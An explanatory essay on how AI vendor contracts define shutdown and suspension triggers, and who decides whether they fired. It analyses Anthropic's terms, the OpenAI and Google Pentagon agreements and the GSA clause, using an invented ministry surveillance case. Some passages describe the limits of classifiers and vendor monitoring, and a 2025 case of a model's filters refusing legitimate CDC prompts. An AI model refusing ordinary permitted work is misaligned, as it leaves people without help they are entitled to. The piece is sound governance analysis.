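# Who judges whether a shutdown trigger has fired in AI deployment contracts

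## What a shutdown trigger is and what has to be decided

Companies that sell access to AI models usually attach a list of forbidden uses to the contract, called the *acceptable-use policy*, and keep some power to cut off a customer who breaks it. A *shutdown trigger* is a contract condition that, if it occurs, allows or requires the vendor to suspend or end the service. Somebody has to decide whether the trigger has fired, and that decision, binding for the time being, is the *determination*. When the customer is a small firm sending spam, the vendor decides and its decision usually stands. The determination is harder when the customer is a government, because governments often hold the facts and sometimes have the final say on what the forbidden use means.

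Suppose an interior ministry rents a language model that the vendor runs on its own cloud servers. Officials use it to draft letters, summarise files and occasionally transcribe a recorded interview. The contract forbids "mass surveillance of residents". The vendor's staff then notice that audio transcription on the ministry's account has jumped far above its usual level and stayed there.

The case is invented, but there is reason to worry about transcription in particular. Human linguists and analysts are scarce, as CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* points out, so an intelligence agency has to choose whose conversations are worth their time. A model that transcribes cheaply removes that limit. To the vendor, the start of a bulk listening programme would therefore look roughly like a sudden rise in transcription, but so would a project to digitise thirty years of court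 recordings.

### Five questions

Someone has to answer five questions before the vendor can act on what it has noticed. The ministry can defeat the clause by controlling the answer to any one of them.

- What do the words forbid? The ministry's lawyers may reply that "mass surveillance" means listening without a legal basis, and that a statute covers everything they transcribe.
- What happened? The vendor has usage figures. The ministry has the recordings, and it can call them an archive project and classify the details.
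- Who makes the determination? If the contract leaves this to the ministry's own legal department, the vendor can be right about the words and the facts and still have no trigger.
- Who can carry out the stop? The vendor can here, since it runs the servers. Had the ministry installed a copy on its own machines, a determination against it would be a letter.
- What happens meanwhile? If the service runs until the dispute is over and the dispute takes two years, the ministry can finish the programme first.

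In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, similarly asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop and whose knowledge counts. He worries that with AI agents, systems that act through software tools with little supervision, these roles fall to different people. Whoever has the legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, whoever sees the danger first may have neither, and whoever earns money from the system may not want to interrupt it. The vendor in the example is in that last position, since the jump in transcription also increases its revenue.

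Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring mostly lacked clear authority to intervene, while cases involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical capacity. The incidents come from a public database, not from contract disputes, so the 80% figure does not estimate how often shutdown clauses fail. Still, surveillance through a transcription service looks more like the first group, where somebody could have cut the service off but nobody clearly had the right to.

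In ordinary procurement, too, knowledge and control can belong to different parties. In 2026 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause for AI suppliers and received more than 75 comments. The FedScoop reporter K. Sophie Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes objections from both ends of the supply chain. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might never receive any government data. Both companies would like lighter duties, which is a reason to discount their objections somewhat. But if the ministry bought its model through such a platform, the answers to the second and fourth questions would probably be different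 companies, and neither might have a direct contract with the other's customer.

### Suspension, termination and the time in between

*Suspension* temporarily stops all or part of the service while the contract continues. *Termination* ends both the contract and the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that use its Claude models, allow both under quite different conditions.

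To terminate for a material breach, either side must give 30 days' notice describing the breach, and the contract survives if the other side puts things right within that time. Lawyers call this a *cure period*. It suits a late invoice, which a customer can cure completely. It suits surveillance badly. The ministry could transcribe for 29 days, stop on the thirtieth, keep the transcripts and be a customer in good standing. (Whether that counts as a cure depends on the drafting, and a careful drafter would require deletion as well.)

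Suspension under the same terms requires no such wait. Anthropic may suspend access to "any portion or all" of the services if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking the law or the usage policy. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is cured, and it owes nothing for the customer's losses. In the example, the vendor could suspend only transcription and leave the letters and file summaries running.

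Anthropic can also end the contract for convenience, meaning without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. A vendor with that right never has to show that a trigger fired. A ministry that planned to rely on the model for years would presumably negotiate to remove that right, and the vendor would then have only the trigger to rely on.

The fifth question needs a *default rule*, which here means a rule for what happens to the service while the parties disagree or nobody decides. Lawyers use the phrase more broadly, for any rule that applies unless a contract overrides it. Under Anthropic's terms, a suspended customer stays suspended during a dispute. It can send a notice of dispute, negotiate for 45 days and then go to a single arbitrator, or ask a court for an urgent order. US federal contracting normally works the other way. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George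 Washington University, explains that a contractor in a dispute typically has to keep performing and claim relief, usually money, later. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she doubts that vendors can police military uses by contract, in large part because the contested use is months or years old by the time anyone resolves the dispute.

So two vendors with the same contract wording and the same evidence could respond in opposite ways. One might switch transcription off and wait for the ministry to complain, while the other keeps transcribing and prepares a claim for damages.

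The default should not always be "off", because an abrupt shutdown can cause harm. Engineers often choose "off" for chemical plants, and Perez notes that a common design drives the process to a safe state if power or signal fails. But he also stresses that an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, which is why operators shut a plant down in a set order. If the ministry's account also handles calls to an emergency line, switching everything off at once would hurt the residents whom the clause protects.

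### Illegal use and forbidden use

Vendors write two kinds of condition that are easily confused. An *illegality trigger* fires when the customer breaks the law. A *misuse trigger* fires when the customer does something the contract forbids, even if it is legal. Anthropic has a clause for each. The first requires both sides to comply with the laws that apply to them, and the second requires the customer to follow the usage policy.

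Developers who publish models for download also combine the two. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the policies and licences of five model families, and all five restrict both breaches of law and other uses that the developer chose. DeepSeek, for example, restricts military use. The consequences vary more than the prohibitions. A violation leads to termination under the Llama 4 licence, restricted use under the Gemma and DeepSeek licences, and steps such as warnings and removal under Qwen's policy.

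The distinction between the illegality trigger and the misuse trigger matters little for most customers, because the law changes slowly and they have no hand in changing it. But a ministry's government can propose a statute that authorises bulk transcription, and once parliament passes it, the illegality trigger no longer covers the programme. The misuse trigger still does, because the parties themselves agreed on the forbidden use. An *any-lawful-use clause* removes the misuse trigger and keeps only the illegality trigger, by letting the customer use the system for every purpose the law allows with no further vendor limits. According to Tillipman, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that such language go into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon uses the same formula.

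An illegality trigger can also concern the vendor's own conduct. Anthropic may terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service, whatever the customer is doing with it. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Perez reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, even though its customers had broken no rule. It did not restore worldwide access to Fable 5 until July 1.

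### A right to suspend and a duty to suspend

Anthropic's suspension clause uses the word "may", which gives the company a *right* to suspend that it can choose not to use. Under a separate clause, it does not lose that right by delaying. If the wording were "shall suspend", the company would have a *duty* to suspend and would breach the contract by doing nothing after it saw the trigger fire.

A duty may not be much stronger in a two-party contract, because the vendor owes it to the ministry, and a ministry that is secretly listening to its residents won't sue the vendor for failing to cut it off. Someone else has to be able to enforce the duty, such as a regulator or an outside body to which the contract gives that power.

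Legislators can impose duties without this difficulty, though not necessarily on the vendor. Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires the *deployer* of a high-risk system, the organisation that uses it (the ministry in the example), to suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents certain risks. Perez adds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when use may resume.

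### What a party can see and what it can prove

Suppose the vendor does learn the truth. On a call, the ministry's project lead mentions to one of the vendor's support engineers that the recordings come from a regional telephone exchange. Both sides now know what is going on, but nobody recorded the call and the files are secret. Three months later, the project lead tells an arbitrator that they remember saying "training archive", and the arbitrator has only the engineer's word against the project lead's.

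Economists would call the fact *observable*, because both parties know it, but not *verifiable*, because neither can prove it to an outsider who has to rule on it. The distinction is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that leave out contingencies the parties care about. An arbitrator can't enforce a clause that depends on an unverifiable fact, even if the clause looks complete on paper.

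Critics, notably Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, disputed that this should limit contracts so severely and attacked the theory's foundations. *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1998) answered with a model meant to make the theory rigorous. The critics argued that if both parties know the truth, a contract can make them report it. In a crude version, the vendor and the ministry each tell the arbitrator privately what the recordings are, and both pay a heavy fine if the reports differ. If each expects the other to be honest, each does best by being honest too.

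*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) explains that the more refined schemes in this literature are vulnerable to renegotiation. These schemes threaten to fine both sides if their reports differ. Once that happens, neither side wants to pay, so both have a strong reason to cancel that part of the contract and settle. A ministry that foresees this has much less to fear from lying. The paper then examines what hard evidence would have to exist for a contract to survive renegotiation. For the ministry's contract, the practical counterpart is a record, made at the time, that the project lead cannot later reinterpret.

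More often the vendor will not know the truth at all. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, models this situation. One party's income, *y*, is random, and only that party sees it unless someone pays for an audit. The contract fixes in advance the payment *g(y)* and the set *S* of incomes at which an audit takes place. Townsend proves that the informed party will stick to such a contract only if two conditions hold:

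- Outside *S*, the payment is a constant, *C*. If it varied with an income nobody checks, the informed party would always act as if the income were whichever one costs least.
- Inside *S*, the payment plus the cost of the audit is less than *C*. Otherwise the informed party would never ask for the audit.

An ordinary loan works this way. Suppose a borrower owes 100 and an audit costs 10. If the project earns 150, the borrower repays the 100 and there is no audit. If it earns 60, the borrower declares bankruptcy, spends 10 on the audit and pays the lender the remaining 50.

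The ministry is in the borrower's position. Its private information is what the recordings are, and the "payment" is whether it keeps the service. The first condition implies that where nobody inspects, the outcome cannot depend on what the ministry is doing, so the service continues and the clause has no effect.

The second condition is arguably a bigger problem. Townsend's borrower asks for the audit because proving a bad year reduces the debt. A ministry that is spying on residents gains nothing from an inspection and will not request one. So either someone else must be able to start one, or the parties must agree beforehand on a signal that starts it, such as transcription above a stated volume. The inspection need not happen every time, since Townsend also shows that random audits can leave both parties better off than a fixed rule. But he assumes that an audit reveals the truth without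 error, which is unlikely when the inspector is reading files that the ministry has selected.

### Who could make the determination

Four parties could decide whether the ministry has broken its promise. The ministry, as the customer, could decide through its lawyers or an internal inspectorate. The vendor could decide from whatever it sees on its servers. The government of the country the vendor sells from could also decide, as governments do when they attach conditions to exported weapons and check on them after delivery. Or the contract could name a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or a technical expert.

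The parties can also have different people judge whether a trigger has fired at different stages. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer on the first day if it reasonably believes a trigger has fired, and an arbitrator can reverse the decision after 45 days of failed negotiation.

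## Writing the condition and settling who interprets it

Whoever makes the determination has to start from the words of the clause, and those words often settle in advance whose opinion will count. The ministry's contract could limit its use of the model in any of these ways:

- "The Ministry may use the service for all lawful purposes." This is an any-lawful-use clause.
- "The Ministry shall not use the service for surveillance that breaches the Communications Act or Ministry policy." This is a prohibition by reference, which takes its content from rules outside the contract.
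- "The Ministry shall not use the service for mass surveillance of residents, whether or not the law permits it." This is a *named prohibition*, which forbids a described use even if it is lawful.

Under the any-lawful-use clause, the only question is what the law allows, and the ministry's lawyers decide that first. The vendor can have its own view of the Communications Act, but nobody has to act on it. A court may later correct the ministry's lawyers if someone with the right to sue ever finds out how the ministry used the system.

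A prohibition that refers to existing law or policy leaves the same lawyers to interpret it, and if it refers to ministry policy, the ministry can also rewrite that policy. But even if restating the law in a contract adds no new limit, it may give the vendor a grievance of its own. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman says that an AI company generally could not sue over the constitutional rights of the people under surveillance, but it could complain that the government broke its agreement.

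A named prohibition is a misuse trigger, so a new statute does not nullify it. The ministry's lawyers have to argue about what "mass surveillance" means. Unless the contract says who interprets the term, each side will read it its own way until an arbitrator rules.

### The terms OpenAI published

Most of the public evidence on how vendors and governments negotiate these terms comes from the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract and lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company posted the first excerpt on 28 February and added two sentences on 2 March, after a public backlash.

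The basic permission is that the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the whole sentence is an any-lawful-use clause with extra words. On their reading, "consistent with applicable law" repeats "lawful", and "operational requirements" are whatever the department requires. "Well-established safety and oversight protocols" is the vaguest phrase, because no such protocols exist at present and the military could presumably write them itself.

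The weapons sentence bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids nothing if none of these requires human control. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, says the only real restriction beyond obeying the law is obeying department policy, which the department can change whenever it wants.

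The policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can vary by weapon and by type of warfare. So the contract leaves the department to decide how much human judgment its own weapons need.

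The February text bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the constitutional, statutory and executive rules it has just listed. A programme with any constraint at all arguably falls outside this ban.

The March amendment is better. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman thinks the opening phrase could merely reinforce the ban, or could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the agreement also leaves interpretation to the Pentagon.

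The word "intentionally" also worries her, because the parties could dispute whether the ban covers information about particular people that a broader task happens to produce. Such a dispute is plausible. Astral Codex Ten explains that an agency may tap an undersea cable to look for foreign terrorists, "incidentally" obtain data on millions of Americans, keep it, and later search it for one person. By the agency's own account, it did not set out to get any of that data. If a model transcribed all of it, the Pentagon could say that it never intentionally surveilled anyone at home.

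The second sentence of the amendment partly resolves this. It states that the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. US agencies can currently buy a great deal of such data lawfully. If the opening phrase limited the ban to illegal surveillance, the mention of purchased data would have almost no effect, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. On this point the amended contract comes close to a named prohibition, and critics of the February wording were mostly not criticising this sentence. The sentence still does not cover the incidental data, because "deliberate" imposes the same limit as "intentionally".

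OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. Restricting who may use a service requires much less interpretation than restricting what they may do with it.

### Whether a contract can fix today's law

Several of these terms depend on rules that the government can change. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so use must stay within current standards even if the rules loosen. When a user on X asked which words achieved this, Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied with the paragraph on lawful purposes and weapons. Asked about the phrase "applicable law", she said the company had intended it to mean the law at the time of signing.

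Howard and Versweyveld think the words fail to do that, and they also doubt that any words could.

Howard and Versweyveld make a strong case that "applicable law" means the law in force when the contract is performed, which is how contracts normally refer to law. Drafters who want only the law at the date of signing to govern, mostly in international investment agreements, write a *freezing clause*, which would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant that. The closest thing to a freezing clause in OpenAI's excerpt is the reference to "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence containing it as a description of what the directive requires, and find no language there that makes the 2023 text a term of the contract.

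Howard and Versweyveld rest their case about power on a line of Supreme Court decisions showing that a promise cannot stop Congress from legislating. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court held that the railroad could no longer honour the bargain. *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is a closer parallel, because the government itself was a party. Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished the treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld take the decision to mean that the clause covered future statutes.

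However, OpenAI may not need to stop Congress from doing anything. The Mottleys lost because a new law made the promised act illegal. A law that *permits* more surveillance does not make it illegal for the Pentagon to hold back, so the Pentagon could still keep a promise to use one company's product more narrowly than the law allows. *Winstar* arguably helps OpenAI, since the government lost and was liable for breaking its promise. According to the opinion that Howard and Versweyveld quote, a contract "to adjust the risk of subsequent legislative change" leaves legislative sovereignty intact. Their better answer is the *sovereign acts doctrine*, under which the government is not liable for the effect of its public and general acts on its own contracts. That might excuse a breach caused by a new surveillance statute. It seems a less natural fit for a department that loosens its own weapons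 directive and then relies on the looser version.

Tillipman is more cautious in her article for Washington Technology. The date after the directive suggests that the contract refers to one particular version, but it isn't conclusive without the wording that incorporates the directive. If the unpublished text does tie these authorities to a date, she writes, it would restrict the government more than current law does, and could hold it to the older standard even after Congress or the Pentagon relaxed that standard.

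One more sentence in the contract could have settled which version of the directive applies: "References to Directive 3000.09 are to the text of 25 January 2023, whatever changes the Department later makes." Nothing OpenAI has published does this. Even with that sentence, the Pentagon would still decide what "appropriate" means in the 2023 text.

### Anthropic's exceptions and Google's reported terms

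Anthropic wanted named prohibitions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, asks for two exceptions to lawful use: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. For mass domestic surveillance, he gives an example rather than a full definition. In it, the government buys records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI assembles them into a picture of each person's life.

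He regards that as lawful today, so a clause that referred to existing law would not have covered the case he cared about. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent Anthropic revised wording, which the company said "made virtually no progress" on either exception. Anthropic refused to sign, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The two sides have been fighting over that designation in court since.

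Google's terms, if the reports are accurate, mention the same two subjects and restrict very little. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, a technology news site, about the deal Google made in April 2026. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It lists two uses, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for", and the sentence ends "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

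"Not intended for" describes a purpose, and "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" that lawyers use for a duty. The ending is also ambiguous. If "without appropriate human oversight" applies to both items in the list, mass surveillance is acceptable as long as an official supervises it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

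The companies also differ in how much control they keep over the *safety stack*, which is the training, filters, classifiers and monitoring that a vendor runs around its model. When a filter blocks a request, the vendor's interpretation of the forbidden use takes effect at once, and the customer has to object afterward. Whoever controls the filters therefore has some interpretive authority, whatever the contract says about vetoes. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its stack, which it keeps on its own cloud. Google reportedly has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

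OpenAI's discretion may be narrower than it sounds. Tillipman asks which term prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use, and the published excerpts don't settle it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that contract papers the Pentagon released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit describe models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

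Much of this debate therefore concerns wording that outsiders have not seen. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the same lawsuit produced on the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies. Many of those pages are heavily redacted.

| Vendor | Text available to outsiders | Known only from reports or the company's account |
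|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excerpts posted on 28 February and 2 March 2026; a partly redacted amendment of 27 February | Any clause that fixes the law at a date; the terms behind its "full discretion" over the safety stack |
| Anthropic | Redacted papers from its 2025 prototype agreement | The exact wording of its two exceptions, and of the Pentagon's counter-offer |
| Google | Redacted papers from its 2025 prototype agreement | The April 2026 terms for classified work |

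Reuters could not verify the Google report. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed to the newspaper that the agreement includes "lawful use" language. The article also quotes the line about vetoes. The duty to adjust filters has no official confirmation.

### The Pentagon memo and the civilian clause

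The Pentagon's position goes back to a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman notes that the second instruction plausibly covers filters and refusals as well as contract terms. A vendor could therefore sign the any-lawful-use clause and still supply a model that the memo directs officials to avoid.

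Civilian procurement began to move in the same direction, then at least partly reversed. The General Services Administration's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose" for the life of the contract. It barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although vendors would not have had to retrain the model. The draft also overrode any conflicting vendor policy. For a civilian agency in the ministry's position, these terms would have removed both the misuse trigger and most of the filters.

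Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, found a contradiction in the refusal ban. Some vendors block medical or legal questions because the model may be confidently wrong, and the same draft required truthful answers. A vendor that removed the block could breach the truthfulness duty, while one that kept it could breach the refusal ban. (Other refusals only protect the vendor's reputation, and she concedes that removing those would not make the answers worse.)

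After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a revision on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare it with the March draft and report that it dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the refusal ban. The June licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only commercially available features. Under this approach, the parties list what the customer may do instead of what it may not do, and the customer has to show that a disputed use is on the list. The ministry would find it harder to fit a telephone exchange under "drafting letters and summarising files" than to dispute whether its use counts as "mass surveillance".

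The clause is now in use. GSA issued it as a *class deviation*, a departure from its standing regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the effective date as 19 October 2026 and adds that contracting officers may also change existing contracts. The final text still overrides conflicting vendor terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also strengthens the government's power to suspend use. The June version allowed suspension until the vendor fixed a performance problem, and the final text allows it "at any time".

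### Should an accountable government interpret the limits?

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put its case bluntly: "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, in a statement that Common Dreams quotes. There is a serious argument behind this. Spelled out, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about force and intelligence belong to the state, because its officials answer to voters, legislators and courts.
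2. Somebody has to interpret a use limit at the moment of use, and that person in effect decides whether the operation goes ahead.
3. Nobody elected the vendor's executives, and voters cannot remove them.
4. So the vendor should not interpret the limit.
5. The government is the accountable party, so it should interpret the limit.

Few of the people involved reject the first premise. Amodei writes that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of the military deals, told The Intercept that companies should not be making determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". The second premise also has force, because a vendor that interprets "mass surveillance" during a live operation could stop the operation halfway.

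The problem is the step from 4 to 5. "The government" in premise 1 includes courts and a legislature, but the interpreter in 5 would usually be the department that wants to use the system. Astral Codex Ten observes that under the weapons directive, the institution that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Similarly, if the ministry's legal department approves the ministry's transcription programme, the ministry is judging its own case. A judge or a parliamentary committee would serve democratic authority at least as well. Khlaaf wants independent assessment of AI risks and does not trust the companies.

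Secrecy weakens the claim of accountability, because voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. A US intelligence director once answered "no" under oath when a senator asked whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. By Astral Codex Ten's account, the agencies used "collect" to mean searching a database and "gathering" to mean filling it. The public couldn't hold anyone responsible for a programme hidden by those definitions. Vendors often don't know how their tools are used either. The Intercept reports that Amodei, asked whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, said he did not know.

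The law also predates models that can read every message in a large database. When human analysts had to do the reading, no agency could manage this, even with data it had bought lawfully, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. Now that a model can do it, the practice is "lawful" partly because legislators haven't yet voted on it. Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should fix the law and companies shouldn't fill the gap. Tillipman also wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. But in April 2026, Axios found Congress far from passing any limits on military AI, and a contract signed that month still had to contain some rule.

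The vendor's freedom to decline work is a different sort of reply, since it accepts all five steps. A company that refuses to sell for a purpose is not commanding the army, which can buy elsewhere. Amodei grants that the department may choose contractors who share its vision. Vendors restrict government use of their products all the time, as Tillipman's Washington Technology article explains, and when agencies buy commercial software on commercial terms, the vendor's acceptable-use policy is the normal starting point. In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon may drop Anthropic's model but may not punish the company for refusing its terms, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. (An appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports, so the position is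 not settled.)

But this freedom supports the vendor's right to write a condition that the customer can accept or refuse before signing. It gives much less support to a right to decide alone, a year later, what an undefined phrase meant. If the ministry signed a ban on "mass surveillance" and the vendor now says that this covers traffic cameras, the ministry can reasonably object that it never agreed to that. A more exact description of the banned act would leave less to interpret. The democratic argument is therefore a decent reason to keep the vendor from being the final interpreter of vague words, but a poor reason to strike out a named prohibition that the government has read and signed.

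### Testing a clause and rewriting it

Suppose the ministry's lawyers send back this draft: "The Ministry shall not intentionally use the service for mass surveillance of residents, consistent with applicable law." A vendor's lawyer could check it as follows.

- Does it define the forbidden act? No. "Mass" might mean a thousand people or everyone, and "surveillance" might exclude recordings that nobody has listened to yet.
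- Does it cover incidental results? Probably not, because of "intentionally". If the ministry records a whole telephone exchange to find one smuggler, it can say that the other callers were never its target.
- Whose legal opinion counts? In practice the ministry's, since "consistent with applicable law" makes the answer turn on statutes that its lawyers interpret first.
- As of what date? The draft gives none, so a statute passed next year could empty the clause.

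A tighter version might read:

> 1. The Ministry must not use the service to transcribe, translate, search, summarise or score the private communications, or the location, browsing or purchase records, of more than 200 residents in any 30 days.
> 2. Paragraph 1 applies however the Ministry obtained the material, including by purchase, and whether or not those residents were the object of the search.
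> 3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to recordings of public court hearings, to calls that residents make to the Ministry's published numbers, or to residents whom a court order identifies individually.
> 4. Paragraph 1 applies whether or not the law permits the use. "Court order" means an order under the Communications Act as it stood on 1 March 2026. Any stricter later law also applies.
> 5. If the parties disagree about whether a use falls within paragraph 1, the written opinion of [named reviewer] binds both until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise.

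Under the second paragraph, the reviewer counts people instead of inquiring into the ministry's intentions. The third protects the court archive and the emergency line. The date in the fourth prevents a looser definition of "court order" from widening the exception, while the last sentence lets the law become stricter. The fifth doesn't specify who the reviewer should be, because the definition works whether the reviewer is a court, a technical expert or the vendor.

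The number 200 in this version is arbitrary, and a ministry could stay under it by spreading its work over several accounts unless the contract adds them together. A health ministry that traced contacts during an epidemic would breach paragraph 1 on its first day, so the contract would need another exception, and each exception gives the lawyers another term to interpret too broadly. Someone who can open the recordings also has to do the count, and in the example only the ministry can open them.

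## Whether the vendor can see the use and switch the service off

Someone has to read what the ministry sends to the model to count the residents in its recordings, and has to control the servers to act on that count. Both depend on where the model runs, and there are roughly four possibilities.

| Where the model runs | Who sees prompts and logs | Who sees risk scores | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
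| The vendor's own cloud | The vendor, unless the contract limits what it keeps | The vendor | The vendor |
| A partner company's cloud | The partner and the ministry; the vendor only if the contracts say so | Whoever runs the filters | The partner, perhaps at the vendor's request |
| A classified network | The ministry, and any outside staff with security clearance | Whoever runs the monitoring there | The ministry, or a cleared company that operates the servers |
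| The ministry's own machines | The ministry | The ministry, if it leaves the monitoring on | The ministry |

A *risk score* is a number from an automatic filter, or classifier, that estimates how likely a request is to involve a forbidden use.

A contract can change these typical arrangements. A ministry that rents the model on the vendor's cloud might require the vendor to delete every prompt immediately. The vendor would then have only billing data, such as the hours of audio on each account. Such data can still be useful. Microsoft, for example, used its own business records when it reviewed an Israeli military customer in 2025.

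The most detailed public account of who controls what is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin's August 2026 judgment for Anthropic. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, though nobody had accused the agency of wrongdoing. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. So a vendor's filters can interrupt a customer even when nobody at the company has decided that a trigger fired.

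The vendor's ability to stop the service varies across the four arrangements, but the customer can stop using the model in all of them. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Claude on 27 February 2026, the government's personnel office announced that it had blocked access "effective immediately", and Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks.

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

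OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon covers classified networks, but the company says it has nearly as much control there as on its own cloud. It says that the deployment is cloud-only and that it runs the safety stack itself. This will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government's users, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms.

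If this is accurate, a vendor can see how its service is used on a classified network, but only if its staff or software has a role there.

"Verify" still overstates what a classifier can do, since it could at best establish that nobody typed an obviously forbidden request. If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which devices spent the night at the same address, a classifier can recognise location data. But it probably can't tell whether the phones belong to Americans, whether the agency bought the data, or whether a court order covers the search. Whether OpenAI's amended terms forbid the search depends on whether the phones belong to Americans and whether the surveillance was deliberate, which a classifier can't detect either.

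The cleared engineers could ask the analyst what the table is for, but the answer would often be classified, and they might not be allowed to repeat it to OpenAI's management, let alone an arbitrator. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give error rates for the classifiers or specify who would receive an alert and what that person could do about it.

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself ("edge deployment"). That is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a weapon with a good data link, since a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the instruction.

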